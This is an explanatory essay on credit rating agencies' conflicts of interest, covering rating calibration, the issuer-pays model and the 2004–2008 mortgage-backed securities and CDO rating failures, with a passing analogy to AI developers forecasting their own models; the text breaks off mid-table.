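# Credit rating agencies as conflicted forecasters: the mortgage failure, the reforms after 2008, and AI developers' forecasts

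## What a credit rating forecasts and who pays for it

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. Companies, cities and national governments borrow by selling bonds. Few buyers have the time or data to examine every borrower, so they rely on credit rating agencies, which are usually paid by the borrower. Before 2008, the agencies gave high grades to many securities backed by US home loans that later defaulted. In 2010, Congress tightened the law on how agencies manage conflicts of interest and report their results. Forecasters in other fields can have a similar stake in what they predict. For example, companies that build AI models forecast what those models will be able to do and how dangerous they may be, and they also sell the models.

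Three firms, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the rating business. At the end of 2023 they accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and for 92% of those agencies' revenue for the year, according to a report SEC staff published in January 2025. The law calls a registered agency a nationally recognized statistical rating organization, or NRSRO, and there were ten at the end of 2024. The 94% figure somewhat overstates the three firms' dominance, because three quarters of all ratings cover government debt, where smaller agencies hardly compete. Without government debt, their share is about 79%.

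### The rating scale

S&P's grades, from highest to lowest, are AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C and D. In S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), AAA means an extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments, and BBB means an adequate capacity that a bad economy could weaken. A borrower rated B can pay now but is more vulnerable if conditions worsen. CC means that S&P regards default as virtually certain, and D means that the borrower has already missed a payment, filed for bankruptcy or done something similar. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA down to CCC, and each step on the scale, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. Moody's uses different labels for the same scale (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on).

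The most important division on the rating scale is between investment grade, which covers ratings of BBB- and above, and speculative grade, which covers everything lower. "Investment grade" once referred to bonds that bank regulators and market participants considered suitable for financial institutions to own, and a lot of money still depends on whether a bond qualifies. But borrowers care about every notch, because a higher rating generally means a lower interest rate.

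### Why an "opinion" is a forecast

The agencies describe ratings as opinions. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines a rating as "a forward-looking opinion about the creditworthiness of an obligor", meaning whoever owes the money, and says in its guide that ratings are "not intended to be a prognosis". Lawrence J. White, an economist at New York University, observed in 2012 that the agencies prefer "opinion" to "judgment" because it makes them sound like an entity that should be protected by the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech.

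A credit rating is a forecast because it concerns a future event that will either happen or not. US rules treat it as one by requiring a registered rating agency (NRSRO) to maintain procedures for assessing the probability that an issuer will default or miss required payments. The agencies also advertise their results as a forecaster would. S&P Global's investor fact book, for example, presents the track record of its ratings as the default rate in each grade.

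A credit rating covers more than default. S&P Global Ratings (2009) explains that its definition of creditworthiness also includes payment priority, recovery (how much investors get back after a default) and the stability of the borrower's credit. A record of defaults therefore tests only the largest part of a rating.

### Rank-ordering and calibration

The same 2009 document states that ratings are primarily relative rankings and "are not measures of absolute default probability". This matters to anyone checking the agencies' work, because a BBB bond should be safer than a BB bond, but S&P does not commit itself to a default probability for either.

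Ratings have good *rank-ordering* if lower grades default more often than higher ones, and good *calibration* if defaults occur as often as forecast. For three imaginary agencies, the table below compares the default rate forecast for each of four grades with the share of debts in that grade that defaulted within five years.

| Grade | Forecast | Agency One | Agency Two | Agency Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
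| A | 1% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| BBB | 3% | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| BB | 10% | 10% | 25% | 7% |
| B | 25% | 24% | 50% | 25% |

Agency One did well on both standards. Agency Two ranked its grades correctly, but its A and BBB debt defaulted four times as often as it had forecast. Agency Three's BBB debt defaulted more often than its BB debt, so even its ranking was wrong.

Real ratings don't include the forecast column. Without it, Agency Three's mistake is still obvious, but Agency Two's can no longer be detected, because its default rates rise steadily as the ratings get lower and no written standard makes 12% too high for BBB.

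This gap matters because it can hide the effects of a conflict of interest. Suppose an agency lifts every rating by a notch to please its clients. The order of the debts barely changes, so the agency can still show that its higher grades default less. But each grade now contains riskier debt than before. This is rating inflation, meaning ratings higher than the evidence about default risk supports, and a test of rank-ordering can miss it.

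The figures that agencies like to quote are mostly evidence that ratings rank companies by risk. S&P Global's *Understanding Credit Ratings* gives the share of rated companies that defaulted within three years as 0.91% at BBB, 4.17% at BB, 12.41% at B and 45.67% at CCC/CC. The steep rise from each grade to the next shows that the grades carry information about companies, but it doesn't show whether 0.91% was the right default rate to expect at BBB.

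The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study, among other things, whether each grade should correspond to a range of default probabilities under standard conditions of economic stress. The SEC staff reported in September 2012 and recommended no further action.

Outsiders can make a rougher check by comparing default rates for the same rating across markets. S&P intends each symbol to connote the same general level of creditworthiness across sectors and over time, and SEC rules require agencies to have procedures for applying each symbol consistently across types of debt. If BBB securities in one market default at many times the rate of BBB company bonds, either the forecasts were wrong or the symbol did not mean what the agency intended. Even this check needs a lot of data, because defaults on good debt are rare. Among 1,000 companies with a true three-year default rate of 0.91%,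 anything from 4 to 15 defaults would be unremarkable. That range assumes that companies default independently of one another, but defaults cluster in recessions, so a single bad period is weaker evidence of bad ratings than the range suggests.

### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroads that he sold to investors. For about sixty years, the industry used this investor-pays model, in which the people who use the ratings buy them. White (2007) recounts in *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry* that the agencies switched to an issuer-pays model in the early 1970s. Under this model, which has prevailed since, the borrower buys the rating and the agency can publish it free to everyone.

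Economists have offered several reasons for the change but have not settled on one. The most common is free riding. A rating is only a few letters long, so once one subscriber knows it, others can learn it for free. Cheap photocopying, which spread at about this time, made the problem worse for firms that sold printed manuals. The theory is supported by *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023), which compares the two models mathematically and finds that investor-pays is efficient if it can overcome free riding, and otherwise produces too little information. Another explanation is the 1970 bankruptcy of the railroad company Penn Central, which left bondholders with unexpected losses and gave sound borrowers a reason to pay someone to vouch for them. But the same shock should have made investors more willing to pay too, so it only partly explains the switch. Lastly,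 the agencies may have noticed that regulation had made ratings nearly essential for borrowers, and charged them accordingly.

Both models create conflicts of interest. An agency paid by issuers may rate too high to keep its clients. The issuer can also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping. An agency paid by subscribers may know that an important subscriber would profit from an upgrade or a downgrade, and subscribers who buy new bonds earn more interest when ratings are low. Subscription agencies also tend to get less access to company managers, and small investors tend to go without their ratings. Economists have since studied what happened to ratings after the switch.

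The agencies' main internal safeguard is to separate sales from ratings. At S&P, the staff who negotiate fees do not vote on ratings, and a committee, rather than a single analyst, decides each one. SEC rules now prohibit an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it also takes part in sales or marketing. The separation does not always hold. In examinations that ended in September 2024, SEC staff found that a senior employee with a sales role at one small agency had talked to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings, after which the agency hurriedly called a rating committee. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings but conceded that it could look like one.

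### How regulators came to rely on ratings

If investors wanted ratings only for information, they would restrain issuers, because inflated ratings would be useless to them. Regulation weakened this restraint. Jeon and Lovo (2013) note that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, became the first regulator to use ratings in 1930, when it began using them to evaluate the bonds that banks held. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying speculative-grade bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" to identify those bonds. State insurance regulators followed with capital rules tied to ratings. White's less charitable reading is that the regulators had handed their own decisions about the soundness of banks and insurers to private companies.

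The rules did not at first define whose ratings counted. According to the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, the SEC created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) in the mid-1970s to settle this for its own purposes, and a March 1976 letter made clear that the category meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other rules then used the same category. Money market funds, for example, could hold only securities that at least two NRSROs placed in one of their two highest rating categories.

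Suppose an insurer must set aside $1 of its own capital for every $100 of A bonds it owns, and $4 for every $100 of BB bonds. A bond rated A that pays as much interest as a BB bond is then a bargain for the insurer, even if its managers think the rating is too high. The issuer also wants the high rating, as does the agency that hopes to be hired again, so nobody in the transaction has a reason to object. Any losses may fall on policyholders or taxpayers.

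Dodd-Frank ordered federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations. But states regulate insurance, and insurers still commonly use NRSRO ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. Private rules also sustain demand for ratings. Many pension funds' and fund managers' investment guidelines require ratings from particular agencies, often the big three by name, and some bond indices admit only bonds that certain agencies have rated.

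### The reputation argument

Defenders of issuer-pays argued that agencies' need for credibility would keep conflicts of interest in check. Issuers pay for a rating because investors believe it, so an agency that inflated one client's rating would gain one fee and put all its future fees at risk. For an agency with thousands of clients, no single fee would be worth that risk. An SEC rule limits dependence on any one client by barring an agency from rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year, although the SEC has granted exemptions. Defenders could also note that the agencies operated under issuer-pays for more than thirty years before the mortgage failure.

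The argument is reasonable, but it depends on conditions that do not hold everywhere. Investors have to be able to see that ratings were too high, which is difficult when defaults are rare and grades have no numbers attached. They also need some way to punish the agency, but rules that make its ratings compulsory keep customers coming whether or not anyone trusts it. White (2010), in *Markets*, makes a similar case against the regulators, arguing that by pushing three firms to the centre of the bond market, they virtually guaranteed that the firms' mistakes would have serious consequences.

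Concern for their reputation should therefore do the most to keep rating agencies honest when there are many issuers, defaults come to light quickly and buyers want accurate ratings. It should have the least effect when a few large clients bring in most of the business, the debt is new and complicated, and buyers themselves benefit from high ratings.

### The law since 2006

- **2006.** The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act set up registration for NRSROs and gave the SEC powers over their record-keeping and conflicts of interest. It also prohibited the SEC from regulating how agencies arrive at their ratings.
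- **2010.** The Dodd-Frank Act added requirements that the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies* page lists by topic. They include performance statistics, internal controls, sales and marketing conflicts, "look-back" reviews when analysts leave, analyst testing and the consistent use of rating symbols. The act also exposed agencies to more legal liability.
- **2014.** In August the SEC adopted the main body of rules under Dodd-Frank, more than three years after proposing them. The 2006 prohibition stayed in force, and SEC staff still do not assess whether an agency's ratings are any good.

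## Home-loan securities, 2004 to 2008

Securities made from American home loans met most of the conditions under which reputation does least to keep a rating agency honest. Large banks repeatedly brought the agencies new and complicated debt, and rating it paid well. Such securities are part of structured finance, the general name for securities made by pooling debts and dividing up the pool. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured finance and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. The three largest agencies' revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to an April 2010 statement by Senator Carl Levin on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

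Most of the losses came from two kinds of home loan, subprime and Alt-A. Subprime loans went to people with poor or short credit histories. Alt-A loans went to people with better credit scores who often did not document their income. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee many ordinary US mortgages, did not guarantee the securities made from these loans, so investors bore the risk of default. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of new mortgages.

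### From home loans to AAA securities

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) pays investors out of the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. If every investor owned an equal share of the pool, every share would be about as risky as the average loan, and a pool of subprime loans would never earn a AAA rating. Issuers therefore divided each pool into slices called tranches, ranked by the order in which they take losses.

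Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, give the example of a pool of $1 billion in loans whose top $850 million is rated AAA. It works like this:

1. The issuer puts the loans in a trust, which collects the borrowers' payments and pays the most senior investors first.
2. When a borrower defaults and the sale of the house does not cover the debt, the lowest tranche takes the loss.
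3. Once the lowest tranche has nothing left, further losses fall on the one above it, and so on upwards.
4. The AAA investors lose nothing until losses reach $150 million, or 15% of the pool.

The industry calls that 15% cushion "subordination". Most deals had further protection. Borrowers usually paid more interest than the trust owed its investors, and the surplus absorbed some losses. Some deals also had outside insurance.

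Rating an RMBS mostly meant deciding how large the cushion had to be. The agency's model simulated many paths for house prices and interest rates and estimated the losses on each. The agency then set the AAA cushion so that losses would exceed it only very rarely, and adjusted it somewhat for factors such as the lender's quality. In the average subprime deal between 2001 and 2007, 82.4% of the securities were AAA, leaving a cushion of 17.6%. In the average Alt-A deal, the cushion was only 6.9%. Fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues had a AAA rating.

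### Why the correlation assumption decided the rating

A cushion of 17.6% is large enough if a few borrowers default each year for personal reasons such as illness or divorce, but it may be too small if many default at once. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and otherwise pay $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

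If the defaults are independent, the chance that both bonds default is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The chance that neither defaults is 90% of 90%, or 81%, so the junior tranche fails the other 19% of the time. The bank can then combine this junior tranche with an identical one from a separate pair of bonds and divide the new pool in the same way. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens 19% of 19% of the time, or 3.6%. It is therefore safer than any of the four original bonds, even though it is made from the riskiest parts of both pools.

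All of this assumes that the bonds default independently. If they all default or all survive together, every tranche has the same 10% chance of failing as a single bond, despite the pooling.

| Security | Fails if | Independent defaults | All default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | It defaults | 10% | 10% |
| Senior tranche | Both bonds default | 1% | 10% |
| Junior tranche | Either bond defaults | 19% | 10% |
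| New senior tranche, from two junior tranches | Each pool has a default | 3.6% | 10% |
| New junior tranche, from two junior tranches | Any of the four bonds defaults | 34.4% | 10% |

Real pools fall between the cases in the last two columns. If ρ is the correlation between the two bonds' defaults, the chance that both default is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a correlation of 0.2 it is 2.8%, so an analyst who assumed independence would estimate the senior tranche's risk at about a third of its true level. Senior investors paid for safety, and a higher correlation moves risk to them from the junior investors. It does not change the total risk in the first pool, because the failure rates of the senior and junior tranches always add up to 20%.

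Home loans default together mainly because of falling house prices. A borrower who loses a job while prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan. If prices have fallen, the sale may not raise enough, and the neighbours would have the same problem. The agencies had little experience with defaults that happen together, because they had built their business on rating companies one at a time, which does not require estimating how likely companies are to fail together.

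### From RMBS to CDOs

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of other debt securities instead of loans. Many CDOs in the 2000s held lower-rated RMBS tranches and turned most of them into new AAA securities, like the new senior tranche in the table. CDOs that held other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

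The second round of pooling made ratings far more sensitive to mistakes. Coval and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation between defaults in the same pool was 0.2. The top 88% of each pool was rated AAA. The tranche below it, which took losses between 6% and 12% of the pool, was rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. They then combined the 40 BBB- tranches into a CDO and divided it at the same points. The top 94% of the CDO, which took losses only after the first 6%, qualified for AAA.

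Next, they supposed that the true default probability was 10% instead of 5%. The AAA tranches of the original pools dropped to around A, but investors' expected payments fell by only 0.01%. In the CDO, the lower of the two AAA tranches lost half its expected payments, and its rating fell below the lowest grade on the scale. With a true default probability of 7.5%, the bonds' ratings would have fallen only a notch or two, but the same CDO tranche would have dropped from AAA to around BBB.

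These inputs do not come from mortgage data, and the simulation generously assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated. But it predicts that if the agencies underestimated mortgage defaults, AAA RMBS should have suffered many downgrades but small losses in the crisis, while AAA CDO tranches should have suffered both downgrades and large losses.

### Downgrades and losses

In July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime RMBS within a few days. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs. These figures are from *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the April 2011 report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured finance tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. The Inquiry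 Commission's final report (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

A downgrade is a change of forecast and does not always lead to a loss. Holders of a security that slips from AAA to AA+, for example, will probably still be repaid in full. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) measured losses on RMBS issued up to 2008 without a government-backed guarantee. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3% of their principal on average, and the subprime ones among them had lost less.

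Even so, a loss of 2.3% is high for AAA debt. In Fitch's historical data, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, the chance of default within ten years is 0.19% for corporate bonds rated AAA and 3.74% for those rated BBB. If investors recover half of what they are owed after a default, the expected losses are about 0.1% and 1.9%. By this rough measure, AAA RMBS lost more than 20 times as much as expected for AAA bonds and slightly more than expected for BBB bonds. The comparison is harsh in one respect, because it sets a single terrible period against a long-run average.

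Some holders of the securities were harmed even though the eventual losses were small. The Senate report says the downgrades set off sales of assets that had lost their investment-grade ratings, and sellers had to take whatever price the market offered. In October 2009, two indices that tracked a small selection of AAA subprime securities from late 2006 and early 2007 stood at about 34% of face value.

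CDOs did much worse. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), a study from Columbia Business School, cites an estimate by Cordell and colleagues that 727 CDOs worth $641 billion would lose $420 billion, or about two thirds. That figure includes the junior tranches, which were supposed to take losses first, but about 80% of a typical CDO of this kind was rated AAA. Even if everything below AAA was wiped out, the AAA tranches would still have to lose more than half their value for total losses to reach two thirds.

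As in the simulation, the actual damage was concentrated in CDOs linked to mortgages. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tracked 916 CDOs until July 2009. By then, 78.6% of the AAA tranches in CDOs backed mostly by mortgage securities had lost that rating, against 30% in CDOs backed by company loans.

### The case for honest error

The simulation also supports the agencies' main defence, because it shows that a modest mistake about home loans, amplified by two rounds of pooling, would have been enough for them to fail badly without cheating.

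There were good reasons to expect such a mistake. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so records of how these loans performed were short and included no nationwide fall in house prices. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in 2009 that S&P had allowed for some decline, based on data going back to the Great Depression, but that it and virtually everyone else had not expected one so steep. Many banks evidently believed the ratings too. Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute 42% of financial institutions' write-downs to CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debt.

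Ashcraft and colleagues, who had no fees at stake, built their own model of mortgage defaults, and it still predicted far fewer defaults than occurred on the last loans made before the crash. They cite Gerardi and colleagues, who found that models of this kind perform reasonably well when given the house prices that actually followed. This suggests that the models' largest error was the house-price forecast, which nearly everyone got wrong.

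Several economists have checked whether the agencies' errors were honest. An agency that was merely mistaken about house prices would be equally mistaken for large and small clients. It would ask for more protection against losses when it could see that loans were getting riskier, and its departments would use similar assumptions for the same security.

### RMBS standards during the boom

Ashcraft and colleagues asked whether the securities' cushions against losses kept pace with the risk of the loans. They studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained about 12 million loans and made up nearly 90% of that market.

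To avoid judging the agencies with hindsight, the researchers re-estimated their default model every six months, using only data an agency could have had at the time. They limited the model to information the agencies used, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and recent changes in local house prices. They then calculated how large the AAA cushion was for a given level of risk, after allowing for insurance and other protection.

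Relative to risk, cushions grew from 2001 to 2004 and then shrank. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, the risk-adjusted cushion fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals, which are large drops compared with average cushions of 17.6% and 6.9%. This happened because actual cushions stayed about the same while the loans got worse, not because the agencies openly loosened their requirements.

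Michael Kanef of Moody's defended the firm before the Senate in 2007 by saying that it had raised its loss expectations and its cushions by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Ashcraft and colleagues also find that subprime cushions rose, but the increase had stopped by the end of 2004, before the worst loans were made.

Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of the decline in risk-adjusted cushions. Agencies might be justified in overlooking that half, since they try to keep ratings stable through short-term swings in the economy. Most of the rest came from riskier loans, which they had no such reason to overlook.

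The researchers also found that deals with many "low-doc" loans, made with little or no proof of income, did worse than their ratings implied. This was true of deals from every year between 2001 and 2007, including those whose first-year results came in before the crash. In almost every year, the simple default model was better than the cushions at predicting which deals would have the most early defaults.

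Ratings still carried information about relative risk, even as their calibration got worse. Among deals issued at the same time, those with larger cushions against losses generally had more defaults.

This study is good evidence that the loans' growing risk could have been seen at the time, but it does less to explain why the agencies failed to respond. Rating standards slipped when the volume of deals was at its peak, as one would expect if fees were influencing ratings. But the agencies may simply have reacted slowly, falsely reassured because few loans made between 2003 and 2005 defaulted early. Ashcraft and colleagues call their results inconclusive on incentives, and the tightening of standards before 2005 does not fit well with the idea that a growing market steadily corrupted the agencies.

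### Adjustments to the CDO model

Griffin and Tang examined judgement more directly, because they could see both an agency's model output and what the agency then did. Their data cover 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and come from one of the three large agencies, which they do not name.

The agency's model estimated the loss that the pool should exceed only about as often as a AAA bond defaults. If that loss was 30%, the top 70% of the CDO could be rated AAA. The researchers checked that the model was conventional by building a simple simulation and giving it the same average inputs. The results were close, with a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation between the model's AAA share and the share the agency approved was only 0.49. On average, the agency approved 12.1 percentage points more AAA securities than its model supported, and 84% of its adjustments were upward.

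| CDOs | AAA share in the model | Adjustment (points) | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 63.4% | +12.1 | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | +26.8 | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model share | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |
| Backed mostly by mortgage securities | 71.7% | +8.1 | 79.8% |
| Backed by company loans | 56.6% | +16.0 | 72.6% |

The weakest CDOs got the largest upward adjustments, so very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size. Agencies say they consider factors that their models leave out, which could have justified the adjustments. Griffin and Tang tested several of these factors, including the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, and found that together they explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. A separate analysis of cash flows, available for 408 CDOs, did not justify the extra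 AAA securities either.

CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered more downgrades than the others, even in comparisons that allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the adjustments had reflected expert knowledge missing from the model, these CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. The downgrades are therefore evidence against that explanation, but they do not prove that the analysts were trying to please clients. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could still explain the pattern.

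The table also shows that the adjustments can explain only part of the disaster. They were smallest in the CDOs backed mostly by mortgage securities, which did worst, and largest in those backed by company loans, which did much better. Even without adjustments, the model would have rated about 72% of the average mortgage-backed CDO AAA. Most of the error in rating those CDOs must have come from the model or its inputs, which included the agencies' existing ratings of the RMBS.

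The agency's use of a looser default standard than it published is especially hard to explain as a forecasting mistake. The agency published the maximum default probability that it would accept for each rating, but the 2012 version of Griffin and Tang's study found that 91.2% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the standard for AA. From about April 2007, most new CDOs met the AAA standard, while the agency kept applying the looser standard to the older ones. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. On its own, the looser standard added only 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share. But they estimate that with neither the adjustments nor the looser standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

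Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the team within the agencies that rated new CDOs with the team that monitored them afterwards. The team that rated new deals, and so helped to bring in fees, used more favourable assumptions. Under the monitoring team's methods, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test. Griffin and Tang concluded that neither changes in the pools nor the worsening market of 2007 could account for the gap. A widely shared blind spot about house prices cannot account for it either, because it should have affected both teams.

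Issuers could put pressure on an agency because they had its software and could estimate the result before asking for a rating. If they disagreed with the agency, they could pay a small fee and go to another one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This pattern is easier to explain as competition for business than as independent error.

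### Large issuers

A bank that brings a rating agency many deals can offer it more business, or threaten to withdraw more, than a bank that brings only a few. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, looked for signs that Moody's, S&P and Fitch treated large issuers of mortgage-backed securities more generously. They could not observe generosity directly, so they used yields, because investors demand a higher yield when they think a security is riskier than its rating implies.

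During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, both AAA and lower tranches from large issuers paid higher initial yields than similar securities from small issuers. The extra interest over the benchmark was about 10% higher, according to the trade publication HousingWire. If a small issuer's security paid 0.40 percentage points above the benchmark, a comparable one from a large issuer would have paid about 0.44. Large issuers' securities later fell further in price than small issuers' securities did.

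These results fit favouritism better than a general mistake about house prices, which should have affected all issuers alike. But large issuers might have packaged worse loans in ways that the ratings and the data did not capture. Ashcraft and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the study on this point, noting that it could not control for deal structure or loan quality. Prices in a panic also reflect fear and forced selling as well as expected defaults.

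If investors suspected large issuers, they demanded very little extra return for it. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found that prices followed ratings more closely than the ratings' power to predict defaults justified. This matters for the reputation argument because investors who rely heavily on ratings are poorly placed to punish an agency for inflating them.

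### The Senate investigation

Statistics can show that ratings were too favourable, but motives are easier to find in what people wrote at the time. The Senate subcommittee spent two years collecting documents from Moody's and S&P, but did not investigate Fitch. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the documents showed both firms had failed to act on internal warnings about the mortgage market. The subcommittee concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis, and Levin said in his 2010 statement that they "did it for the money".

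In an S&P email among the Senate's exhibits, an employee doubted that the firm could claim to be following its published methods, because its approach to structured finance was "inherently flexible and subjective". The email is consistent with the gap that Griffin and Tang measured between an agency's model and its ratings, but it does not show that the firm was dishonest, since an agency can use judgement honestly.

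The emails also need to be weighed against the number examined. In the most famous one, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". It came from a 2008 SEC examination that covered more than two million messages. Griffin and Tang noted that the evidence of misconduct at that point was mostly a few embarrassing emails. What the agencies really believed became central to the fraud cases that governments later brought against them.

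Some of the most informative testimony concerns the agencies' failure to spend more on their ratings. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Inquiry Commission in 2010 that he had not thought Moody's was getting the ratings of mortgage-backed CDOs wrong, but that he did think it was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right". Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, told the Senate that S&P had developed a better model based on many more loans, delayed it repeatedly in 2004 and 2005, and never fully adopted it. He thought the new model would have required such large cushions against losses for the riskiest deals that lenders might have stopped making the loans.

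Raiter was speaking with hindsight, and nobody can check what would have happened. But his account suggests that honest error and conflict of interest were sometimes connected. S&P's analysts may have believed their old model's forecasts. The firm also earned a fee for each deal it rated, so it had little financial reason to replace that model with one that would have made many of those deals impossible.

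## What happened when issuers began to pay and when a third agency grew

The mortgage failure combined issuer-paid ratings with new products, soaring revenue and a housing boom, so it cannot show how much harm the payment model alone caused. Ordinary corporate bonds allow a cleaner test, because the agencies had rated them for decades and their incentives changed twice. S&P began charging issuers in 1974, and from the late 1990s Fitch grew into a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's.

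### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

Jiang and colleagues compared each S&P rating with Moody's rating of the same bond, before and after S&P's switch. Companies in general may have become safer or riskier in those years, but a change in a bond's risk should have affected both ratings. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared.

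The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.10 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality. Jiang and colleagues took both traits as signs of a stronger conflict of interest. If S&P had loosened its standards generally, its ratings of other bonds would have risen too.

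The comparison does not show which agency was right before 1974, and S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable explanation of the same change, which is that issuers share more information with agencies they pay. In this study, once agencies charged issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher profits at the companies they rated.

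The findings of these two studies can both be true. Private information can improve how ratings rank companies by risk, while fees raise ratings overall and make them less well calibrated. Private information alone is a weaker explanation for the rise in ratings, since it should include bad news as well as good, unless companies mostly shared the good news.

Long client relationships provide another check, because an agency should learn more about a company the longer they work together. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often, which better information would not explain. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it.

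An agency can also start rating more generously without changing who pays. Moody's went public in 2000. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* that its ratings then became more favourable than S&P's, especially for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. Both agencies charged issuers throughout, so the more likely cause is that Moody's new shareholders made it more eager for revenue.

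### Fitch's growth and the incumbents' ratings

Fitch dates from 1913 but remained small until new managers recapitalized it in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in financial institutions, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Many policymakers expected this kind of competition to improve ratings. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 was partly an attempt to encourage it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this expectation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using ratings that S&P and Moody's issued between 1995 and 2006.

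Becker and Milbourn compared industries because Fitch grew much faster in some than in others. Fitch's average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17% in the first half of the period to 42% in the second, while its share in air, water and truck transport rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition affects ratings, S&P's and Moody's ratings should have changed more in industries where Fitch grew faster. They allowed for permanent differences between industries and for anything that affected all industries in the same year.

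They found that ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When its share rose by 14 percentage points, which is one standard deviation, ratings rose by an average of 0.19 notches, equivalent to a one-notch rise for about one company in five. After allowing for each company's finances, the figure was about one company in nine. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

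The ratings also became less informative. Their link with bond yields was about a third weaker when Fitch's share was high (at the 75th percentile) than when it was low (at the 25th). Ratings also became worse at separating the companies that would default within three years from those that would not:

| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Default risk of speculative-grade companies, relative to investment-grade | Default risk of B+ companies, relative to BBB |
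|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 times | 2.4 times |
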